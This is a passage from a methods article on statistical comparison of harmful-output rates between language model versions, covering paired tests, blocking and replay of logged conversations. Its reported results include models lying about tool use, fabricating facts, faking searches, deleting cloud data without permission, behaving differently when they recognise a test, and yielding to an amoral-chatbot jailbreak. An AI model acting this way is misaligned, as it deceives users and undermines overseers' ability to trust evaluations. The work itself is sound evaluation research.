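A mixed model, a regression with random terms for groups of related responses, can compare several versions at once, but it is easy to set up wrongly. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) first included a term for the subject but none for the individual question. The standard error for a difference between two models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired figure. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, almost the same as the 1.28 from a simple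 paired calculation.

### How many prompts a rare harm needs

Before running the test, the developer should calculate the smallest difference it could reliably detect. By convention, this minimum detectable effect is the difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.80 standard errors. In the worked example it is 0.16 points, slightly more than the observed 0.14. The result is significant, but the test was slightly too small to reliably detect a difference of that size, and significant results from small tests tend to be larger than the true difference.

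Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ when a share ψ of prompts will be discordant:

n = 7.85 × (ψ − δ²) / δ²

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared. To detect 0.14 points reliably in the example, a developer would need about 13,600 prompts with pairing and 41,400 per version without. The value of ψ has to come from a pilot run or an earlier comparison.

The table shows how many prompts are needed to detect a halving of the harmful-output rate. It assumes one response per prompt and no clustering, and that the old version also fails on four in five of the prompts where the new version fails.

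| Old version's rate | New version's rate | Prompts needed, paired | Prompts per version, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 430 | 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,200 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 22,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 220,000 | 470,000 |

The number of prompts needed for the comparison is inversely proportional to how often the harm occurs. For harms rarer than about one in a thousand, a random sample of everyday prompts would have to be very large, so it makes sense to sample risky kinds of prompts more heavily and weight the results back to the target mix.

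Developers who use standard software to calculate how many prompts they need should check the result. Kotawala tried five formulas and tools on an example that needed 1,028 paired prompts. With three of them, a user would get 515 by multiplying the per-group figure for an unpaired test by (1 − r), a common shortcut for paired data.

The table's figures also hold only if the grader makes no mistakes. A grader that flags 1% of harmless responses at random would make about 2% of all prompts discordant. Detecting the fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would then take roughly 650,000 prompts instead of 22,000. Having people review the discordant pairs would cost much less than running the extra prompts, because a test of 22,000 prompts would produce only about 450 such pairs.

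*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) ran models with and without a speed-up method on the same prompts to test whether the method weakens refusals. For one model, the rate of harmful responses to jailbreak prompts rose by 18.4 points, by an automatic grader's labels. Two people then relabelled both responses to every prompt where the grader's labels differed, without knowing which response came from the faster version, and the rise shrank to 13.6 points. Such a review should also include some pairs that the grader labelled harmless, in case it missed harm.

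A developer who tests many kinds of harm, or many versions, will find some differences by chance. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models gave at least one false positive among their six pairwise comparisons 19% of the time. A common correction is Holm's, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues applied it to 21 tests. Repeatedly checking the results while prompts are still coming in also makes false positives more likely. A method that stays valid under constant checking needed about twice as many prompts in Kotawala's analysis.

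### What the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions measured

A well-known early example shows both the strengths and the limits of the paired design. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same prompts. One set contained 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and people labelled all the responses. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June.

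These totals limit the number of discordant questions but don't determine it exactly. For GPT-4, the exact p-value is at most 0.0025 no matter how many questions both versions answered, so the fall is clear. For GPT-3.5, it is 0.03 if the June version still answered both of the questions the March version had answered, and 0.11 if it answered neither. The totals alone therefore can't show whether GPT-3.5's rise was more than chance, which is why a paired comparison should always report the full two-by-two table.

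Chen and colleagues then put the same 100 questions inside a jailbreak that asked the model to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4's answers fell from 78 to 31, a drop of 47 points compared with 16 for the plain questions. GPT-3.5's fell from 100 to 96, whereas its answers to the plain questions had risen, but a shift of four questions could easily be chance. Each comparison is fair for its own prompts, but none measures the update's effect on ordinary use, because the questions were not sampled from ordinary use.

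The study's most famous result shows that comparing versions on the same prompts can still mislead. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but saw no evidence that it had become less able.

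A later revision of the study added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, a smaller drop than in the original test. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it scored about as well as it would have by always giving the same answer. The March version did better than that, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that both versions were guessing, but the two tests used different kinds of composites. The revision drew its composites at random, including even numbers, which are easy to spot, while Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30. The apparent size of the decline therefore depends heavily on which numbers are in the test.

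If a safety test contains only harmful requests, a version that refuses everything would get a perfect score, and the test couldn't distinguish it from a version that had become better at recognising harm. Adding harmless prompts and reporting how often each version refuses them solves this problem.

Choosing prompts because the old version failed on them also gives a misleading result. In Cacioli's data, among the questions Llama 3 answered correctly at most a fifth of the time, 163 reliably improved in Llama 3.1 and none got worse. Among those it answered correctly at least four fifths of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. A test built from the old version's failures would have shown a large improvement, although overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Safety teams often collect prompts this way because past incidents are an obvious source. These prompts are useful for checking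 that known problems are fixed, but they favour the new version in any comparison of rates.

Test prompts can also leak into a model's training data, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor called contamination in a talk in October 2023. If the new version was trained on refusals to the requests in a public safety test, its harmful-output rate will fall more on that test than on similar requests it wasn't trained on. Pairing can't correct for this, because only one version was trained on the prompts. To check for contamination, the developer can write new prompts of the same kinds, run both versions on them, and see whether the difference between versions is about as large as before. Prompts drawn from recent live traffic are less likely to have leaked, and they reflect how people use the model.

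## Blocking prompts by kind when the two sets differ

Sometimes an evaluator controls the test but can't give both versions the same prompts. An auditor who tests the old version on the provider's servers reveals the prompts to the provider, who could train the new version on them, so the new version needs fresh ones. A benchmark's maintainers may replace its questions every year, and the provider may have retired the old version before the new edition appeared. In live traffic each prompt reaches only one version, so a developer comparing versions in real use has to split users between them at random.

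The evaluator can still control, or at least record, which kinds of prompt each version receives, and then compare the versions within each kind.

1. Choose covariates that predict harm, such as topic, language, the presence of a jailbreak, or a risk score from a classifier that reads only the prompt.
2. Form the blocks before grading any response, because an analyst who has seen the results may draw the boundaries where they favour one version. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), writing about studies that compare patients with people free of the disease, wanted "rigid and unambiguous" selection rules for the same reason.
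3. Assign prompts to versions at random within each block. An auditor who expects to test again can write twice as many prompts as the first test needs, split every block at random, and keep half of them secret until the new version arrives.
4. Compare the two harmful-output rates within each block.
5. Average the differences, weighting each block by its share of the target mix.

With live traffic, the developer usually assigns each user to one version, so that nobody changes version mid-conversation. The developer then has to block on facts recorded before the assignment, such as country and past use, and each user's prompts form a cluster.

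The prompts in a refreshed benchmark usually aren't assigned to editions at random. Different people may have written the two editions, and blocking makes the editions alike only on the covariates the evaluator chose. Maintainers can avoid this problem by writing the prompts for several editions at once and dividing them at random.

### The estimate and its standard error

For each block k, let w be its share of the target mix, O and N the old and new versions' rates, and n(O) and n(N) the numbers of prompts they answered. Then

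difference = Σ w · (N − O)

variance = Σ w² · [ O(1 − O)/n(O) + N(1 − N)/n(N) ]

with both sums running over the blocks. This is standardisation, and it is older than most of statistics. According to Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, an actuary named Neison apparently developed it over Christmas 1843, after hearing a speaker compare districts by the average age at which their inhabitants died. Neison objected that the districts had different proportions of young and old people.

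In the opening table of ordinary and risky prompts, the new version looked nearly three times as harmful because it had answered more risky prompts. When both versions are weighted to the old version's mix of 90% ordinary and 10% risky prompts, the harmful-output rates are 0.59% for the old version and 0.445% for the new. The new version's rate is 0.145 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.085 points and a 95% interval from 0.31 points lower to 0.02 points higher. After blocking, the new version no longer looks more harmful, but the interval includes zero, so the data still don't show that the versions differ.

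On the new version's mix, the difference is larger, at 0.43 points, but the standard error is 0.30, so the evidence is slightly weaker. The formula treats the target mix as known. If the 10% came from a random sample of 10,000 prompts, its uncertainty would add an error of about 0.003 points, which is negligible here.

Keiding and Clayton also describe Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 method for dividing the raw difference between versions into two parts. The method compares the versions' rates on the average of the two mixes, which here is 25% risky prompts. The difference in rates on that mix is −0.29 points and the difference in mix accounts for +1.33 points, which add up to the raw rise of 1.04 points. Reporting both numbers shows readers why the raw rate rose even though the model improved.

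### Standardisation and the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Medical researchers often summarise blocked data with the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio instead. The odds of harm are the number of harmful responses divided by the number of harmless ones, and an odds ratio below 1 favours the new version. With n as the total number of prompts in a block, the formula is

odds ratio = Σ (new harmful × old harmless / n) ÷ Σ (new harmless × old harmful / n)

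For the worked table this gives 32.2/42.0, or 0.77. The odds ratio is 0.50 for ordinary prompts and 0.79 for risky ones, and the combined figure is close to 0.79 because the risky block receives 91% of the weight. The method's significance test gives a p-value of 0.10, close to the 0.09 from the standardised difference.

Standardisation allows the effect to vary across blocks in any way, because it only estimates what would happen on a stated mix of prompts. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is harder to interpret when effects vary. Mantel and Haenszel thought a constant relative risk was usually an untenable assumption, and said their method did not need it. Keiding and Clayton disagree. They argue that neither the numerator nor the denominator of the formula is a meaningful population average, so the result is useful only if the odds ratios in the blocks are roughly equal. In the worked example,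 the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio of 0.77 describes risky prompts fairly well but ordinary prompts badly.

Odds ratios have another defect. Even when every block has the same odds ratio, the overall odds ratio can be different. Suppose a jailbreak test has equal numbers of easy and hard prompts. The old version gives harmful responses to 25% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones, and the new version to 10% and 50%. The odds ratio is 0.33 in both blocks, but the overall rates are 50% and 30%, which give an odds ratio of 0.43. This gap isn't bias, because the prompt mixes are identical. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) uses a similar example to prove that, in general, no choice of block weights can recover the overall odds ratio. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2025), the gap is small unless the blocks differ greatly in risk and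 the odds ratio is far from 1. It also shrinks when harm is rare, because odds and rates are then almost equal. In the worked table, for example, the odds ratio and the rate ratio are both 0.75 on the old version's mix.

The Mantel-Haenszel estimate of the difference in rates weights each block by n(O) × n(N) / n. Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator*, show that it can estimate the average effect in a trial even if effects vary, when the chance of receiving each treatment is the same in every block. A live test that splits every kind of prompt evenly meets this condition, and the weights then match the mix of the traffic. The worked table doesn't meet it, because the new version answered 40% of the ordinary prompts and 80% of the risky ones. The method gives a difference of 0.22 points, which is correct for a mix with 18%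 risky prompts, but neither version had that mix and no one chose it as a target.

The standard error for this estimate depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) explains that a widely used formula ignores differences in effect between blocks, so it suits claims about the cases in the trial but not about the wider population they came from.

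### What blocking adds to a random split

Complete randomisation divides prompts between the versions regardless of kind. If 2,000 of 20,000 prompts are risky, an even split will usually give the old version between 960 and 1,040 of them. Blocked randomisation divides each kind separately, so both versions receive exactly 1,000 risky prompts.

The gain in precision is small when harm is rare. At the rates in the worked table, blocking reduces the standard error only from 0.101 to 0.100 points. Even on risky prompts, about 95% of responses are harmless, so the kind of prompt explains only about 4% of the variation in the labels. On the jailbreak test above, where rates are between 10% and 75%, blocking would reduce the variance by 22%.

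In *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't*, Pashley and Miratrix (2020) simulated experiments with eight blocks of 10 to 20 cases each. Blocking reduced the variance by up to 92% when the blocks predicted the outcome well. When all the blocks had the same average outcome, blocking increased the variance by at most 7%. If the share of cases receiving the treatment also differed between blocks, the increase reached 30%, because some cases then counted for more than others.

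With thousands of prompts, useless blocks barely increase the variance. By Pashley and Miratrix's formula, splitting n cases evenly into K equal blocks with equal average outcomes increases the variance by a proportion of about (K − 1)/(n − 1) when the treatment has no effect. Twenty such blocks in a test of 20,000 prompts would increase it by about 0.1%. Leaving the blocks out of the analysis can be much worse, because if the versions received different shares of each block, the pooled difference is biased even though the assignment was random.

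The smallest block is a matched pair, in which two similar prompts are randomly assigned, one to each version. The standard error and McNemar's test from the paired design apply unchanged. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio becomes the number of pairs in which only the new version produced a harmful output, divided by the number in which only the old one did. The two prompts still differ, so a pair removes less noise than giving both versions the same prompt. Paraphrases would make the closest pairs, but a provider that has trained on one paraphrase has partly trained on the other. An auditor worried about leakage should match on topic and difficulty and vary the request.

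### How many blocks to use

In 1968, William Cochran calculated how much of the bias from a single covariate is removed by dividing the covariate into equal-sized blocks. Two blocks remove 64% of the bias, three remove 79%, five (a popular choice ever since) remove 90%, and ten remove 96%.

These figures assume a bell-shaped covariate, a modest difference between the two groups, and a risk that rises linearly with the covariate. The risk of harmful output rarely rises that way. If nearly all harmful responses come from the 2% of prompts with the highest risk scores, dividing the prompts into fifths by score puts those prompts in one block with many harmless ones. The evaluator should divide the top of the scale much more finely and leave the bottom half as a single block.

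An apparent improvement can come entirely from blocking prompts too coarsely. Suppose, for example, that the risky prompts in the worked table include both plain requests and jailbreaks.

| Risky prompts | Old version: prompts | Harmful | New version: prompts | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 500 | 5 (1%) | 2,500 | 25 (1%) |
| Jailbreaks | 500 | 45 (9%) | 1,500 | 135 (9%) |
| All risky | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 4,000 | 160 (4%) |

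The versions are equally safe on both kinds, and the new one looks better only because a smaller share of its risky prompts were jailbreaks. If the evaluator had assigned risky prompts to the versions at random, those shares would have differed only by chance. Coarse blocks are therefore fairly reliable in a randomised test, but much less reliable in a comparison of two editions of a benchmark.

Keiding and Clayton give a real example from the work of the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 Danish doctors in the study died. Given their ages and the death rates of Danish men as a whole, Westergaard expected 301 deaths, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and other towns, where death rates were higher. With separate death rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392,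 and doctors looked healthy. Westergaard advised dividing the data further until the result stopped changing. This is a good check, but it can only test recorded covariates, and very small blocks make the result vary by chance.

Finer division also produces blocks with prompts from only one version. Mantel and Haenszel measured the information in a block by n(O) × n(N) / n, which is zero if either version has no prompts in the block. In the worked table, the old version answered 1,000 risky prompts, so the information in that block could never exceed 1,000, however many the new version answered. Mantel and Haenszel recommended broad categories in small studies, such as ten-year age groups instead of one-month groups.

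If a block is empty for one version, the evaluator can merge it with a similar block, or remove that kind of prompt from the target mix and report the removal. The Mantel-Haenszel formulas silently give the block zero weight, so a report that uses them should list the dropped blocks. The same problem arises in coarsened exact matching, which applies this kind of blocking to existing logs.

The variance formula gives an uncertainty of zero to a block with prompts but no harmful responses, although a version with no harmful responses to 300 prompts could still have a true rate of 1%. With many such blocks, the standard error is too small.

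### Sampling risky prompts more heavily

About two thirds of the variance in the worked example comes from the old version's 1,000 risky prompts. Testing the old version on another 4,000 risky prompts would reduce the standard error from 0.085 to 0.059 points, while another 4,000 ordinary prompts would reduce it only to 0.084. An evaluator planning a test can therefore give both versions a larger share of risky prompts than the target mix contains, and use the block weights to correct for the difference.

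The next table shows the effect when each version answers 10,000 prompts and risky prompts make up 10% of the target mix.

| Risky prompts per version | Harmful responses expected, both versions | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 104 | 0.100 points |
| 2,500 | 236 | 0.071 points |
| 5,000 | 458 | 0.064 points |
| 9,500 | 856 | 0.159 points |

A test with 5,000 risky prompts is as precise as one with about 24,000 prompts per version in natural proportions. The same difference of 0.145 points would have a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.27, which excludes zero.

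In the last row, the test finds the most harm but gives the worst estimate. Only 500 ordinary prompts per version represent 90% of the target mix, so a single harmful response among them would change that version's rate by 0.18 points, more than the whole difference between the versions. The best number of prompts for a block is proportional to w × √[rate × (1 − rate)], so risky prompts would make up 43% of the old version's sample and 49% of the new version's. This rule requires a rough guess at the rates. Without one, the safe choice is to keep the natural proportions. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) notes that with large blocks, proportional sampling is never less precise than simple random sampling, but dividing the sample equally between blocks can be.

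Pinterest uses a continuous form of this method to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chance of sampling an item is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small minimum so that no item has a chance of zero. Dividing by that chance afterwards restores the true proportions. For three policies, the share of violations in these samples was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share in samples based on views alone.

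In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues also tested how strongly to favour risky items. Using the unchanged score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unchanged score, for the same reason as in the last row of the table.

A poor risk score can make an estimate much less precise while adding little bias. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse at recognising violations, the interval widened by 63% but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes the same argument for blocks formed by an inaccurate or unfair classifier, because the classifier is used only to select items for people to label. An evaluator who also uses the risk score as the grader loses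 this protection.

The usual formula for effective sample size, Leslie Kish's (Σ weights)² / Σ weights², can mislead here. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision. For the test with 5,000 risky prompts per version, Kish's formula gives about 6,100, but the true figure is 24,000. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, whereas this design gives small weights to the prompts most likely to draw harmful output. The block variance formula gives the correct precision.

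Evaluators can save human labelling in the same way. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) covers experiments where a language model labels every document and people label only some. It proposes grouping the documents in each arm of the experiment into blocks, for example by how hard they seem for the model to label, and sampling from each block so that the human labels reduce the error more.

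If the harm is rare even on risky prompts, an evaluator can oversample harmful responses too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful response, with 5% of the samples that simple repetition would need. Importance sampling makes harmful responses more common in the sample, then reweights the results to correct for this. This helps with a few prompts of special concern, but the evaluator still has to choose prompts that represent the target mix.

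### Reusing results when the traffic changes

The harmful-output rate within each block remains useful after the prompt mix changes. If risky prompts rise from 10% to 20% of traffic, the developer can apply new weights to the old rates without running either version again.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of population weighting for models that make predictions from tables of data. One of these models predicted which music-service subscribers would cancel. Weighting requires that the old data include every kind of case in the new population, and that cases with the same recorded covariates still have the same average outcome.

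Leest and colleagues simulated a fall in users' activity and used weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. The average error was 0.01, compared with 0.12 when they assumed no change. They then simulated a database fault that recorded half the users as inactive. Weighting adjusted the estimate as if there were really more inactive users, and its error rose to 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Across twelve other datasets with both a changed population and missing values, the average error was 0.048 with no adjustment, 0.040 with weighting, and 0.026 when they also reproduced the missing values in the old data.

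A change in how a developer sorts prompts could cause the same mistake. If a new topic classifier labels more prompts as medical, the recorded mix changes even though users are asking the same questions, and reweighting would correct for a shift that never happened. The developer should re-sort the old and new prompts with one version of the classifier before calculating weights.

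## Replaying one version's conversations with the other

Replaying the old version's logged conversations tests the new version on real user prompts in their original proportions, so nobody has to write test questions or sort prompts into blocks. In the largest published trial, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use the method, which they call deployment simulation, to forecast how a model will behave after release.

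### The procedure

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. Keep each sampled message and everything before it, which together form the prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new version write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
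4. Fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and grade the new responses. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new version's live traffic with the same grader prompts, and compare the result with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X answering prefixes from model Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. Readers can easily mistake the arrow for an upgrade from X to Y. Let r(X → Y) be the harmful-output rate in that replay, and r(X) the rate in model X's live traffic.

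In the opening table's example, replaying the old version's log with the new version would give a harmful-output rate of about 0.445%. Standardising to the old version's mix of ordinary and risky prompts gives the same rate, but a replay doesn't require knowing which prompts are risky. The new version's live rate was 1.63%, so a replay that compares two versions correctly can still be far off as a forecast of the live rate.

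### How the forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four reasoning ("Thinking") releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a web search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the responses.

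They compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One was that each rate would stay the same as under the previous version. The other used OpenAI's existing safety test, a set of hard prompts selected from live conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. That test covers only nine of the harmful-content categories.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three upgrades, 13 harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them, and the hard prompts for 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the hard prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, replay's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

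Forecasting the rates themselves proved harder. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
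| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay forecast almost exactly the tripling of lies about tools, which a developer who relied on GPT-5.2's rates would have missed. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay forecast that the rate would fall by about 85%, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

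Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods had a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

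The preregistered tests gave similar results. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts, which gives common misbehaviours more influence. Replay beat the previous version's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (one-sided p = 0.66). Its better score on lies about tools roughly offset its worse score on fabricated facts, and its score on calculator hacking then made its average the worse of the two. The test therefore did not support the claim that replay forecasts better than assuming nothing will change.

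Replay predicted the new version's rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The previous rate's error is exactly the change in the rate, so the categories with large changes are the ones where it predicts worst. A developer can't know before release which categories those will be.

Replay scored better than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, p was 0.006. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which favoured replay. Correcting the inputs raised the p-value for the comparison with the previous version's rate from 0.20 to 0.66.

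The team also made its final forecasts when GPT-5.4 was already in use. It registered its first set on March 6, before the model's release, then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until April 21, so the outcomes can't have influenced those forecasts.

A third preregistered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above about 3 per 100,000 responses. The audit of about 700,000 live conversations found none. This result assumes that the audit detects any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is one retrospective case, in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking before users encountered it in GPT-5.1.

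### Separating the prompts from the environment

A replay forecast can be wrong because the new version's users send different prompts, or because the replay software doesn't behave like the live service. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own live traffic:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ]

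The left side is the forecast divided by the live rate. The first bracket compares the same model in the same software on two sets of prefixes, so it isolates the effect of the prefixes. The second bracket compares replay with live service for the same model and traffic, so it isolates the effect of the environment. If one bracket equals 2 and the other equals 0.5, the two errors cancel and the forecast matches the live rate by chance.

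The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

A factor of 2.5 is still large for a comparison of raw rates between versions. In the median category, the live rate changed by a factor of only about 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a change in the prompts could produce or hide a difference of that size. The factor of 2.5 comes from two consecutive releases of one product, measured a few months apart. The prompt mixes could differ more if a router sent risky prompts to one version, as in the opening table, where the same calculation gives a factor of 3.7.

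The prefix factor also depends on how far back the developer samples. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period, hoping to cover more situations and even out seasonal changes. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts, because rates typically varied more while a single version was deployed than between versions. Replaying one version, with one system prompt, on prefixes from each week would show how much of that variation came from users.

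### Replaying the old version too

To compare versions, the developer should also replay the old version on the same prefixes if it can still be run. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000 in live use but 37.6 in replay, and GPT-5.4's rate in replay was 36.5. Comparing GPT-5.2's live rate with GPT-5.4's replay rate would suggest that harassment had fallen by a third, when almost all of that difference came from the replay environment.

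The live rate rose with GPT-5.4, but the two versions had nearly equal rates in replay, so the rise may have come from different prompts or changes to the service rather than from the model. However, a replay that finds only two thirds of the harassment could also miss a real change in the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) showed both a live rate and a replay rate for the old version, GPT-5.4, and the choice of baseline affected how people read the results. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw some kinds of dishonesty rising and others falling sharply, but found "a wash overall" when comparing with the old version's replay. The system card warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates.

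By July, OpenAI was comparing replayed responses from both versions. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on prefixes from GPT-5.5's traffic. Two changes in the harmful-content categories passed its significance test. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and harmful mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test used a 10% threshold with no correction for multiple comparisons, so one of the two changes could easily be due to chance.

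Replaying logged prompts is a paired design, so the standard errors for paired data apply. Pairing may add little precision when harms are rare. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's replayed responses with the originals, accounting for the pairing hardly changed the intervals.

Replaying conversations with both versions removes a bias from the replay environment only if the bias affects both equally. In the GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations made the grader flag facts as fabricated when they weren't, possibly more often for one version than the other. Developers should therefore also compare the old version's replay with its live traffic. For GPT-5.5, the median gap was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty, and some of the gaps for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

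If the old version has been retired, the developer can only compare its logged responses with the new version's replay, so the result includes the full environmental error. After release, the developer can estimate that error by replaying the new version on its own live traffic, and can then correct the comparison if the error was probably similar for the old version. This requires the replay software to stay the same in the meantime. OpenAI changed its replay software so much after April that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened.

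### What replay leaves different

The old version wrote all the earlier replies in a prefix. If it had already given a user half of a dangerous recipe, the new version has to continue a conversation that it might have ended at the first message. The new version could look worse because it continues what the old one began, or better because the old one had already calmed the user down. The prefixes in 5.4 → 5.4 contain GPT-5.4's own earlier replies, so the factor of 2.5 includes both this effect and the change in prompts. A developer can check for the effect of earlier replies by looking separately at opening messages, which have none. For its tests of coding agents, OpenAI drew prefixes from a mixture of traffic from the old version and a near-final new version, which should make the comparison less one-sided.

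Replay also stops after one response, so it can't show how users adapt. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, and one who discovers the new version is easier to manipulate may return with more harmful requests. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Measuring harms that build up over weeks of use would require a different kind of study.

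Tools are harder to reproduce, because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files, databases and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

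To measure realism, they showed a third model the real and the simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% with all of it. In later tests with newer models, the figure was about 42%.

OpenAI has since used this method to compare coding agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, because a paired test would give a p-value below 0.001 even in the least favourable case, where no task drew a flag for both models.

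A more serious concern is that Astra may have behaved better because it recognised a test. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI found a similar gap of 57% after excluding tasks where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

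In earlier work on ordinary chat, replay looked very realistic. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed ones and 5.4% of live ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. Replay's advantage in realism may be shrinking, at least for agents. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

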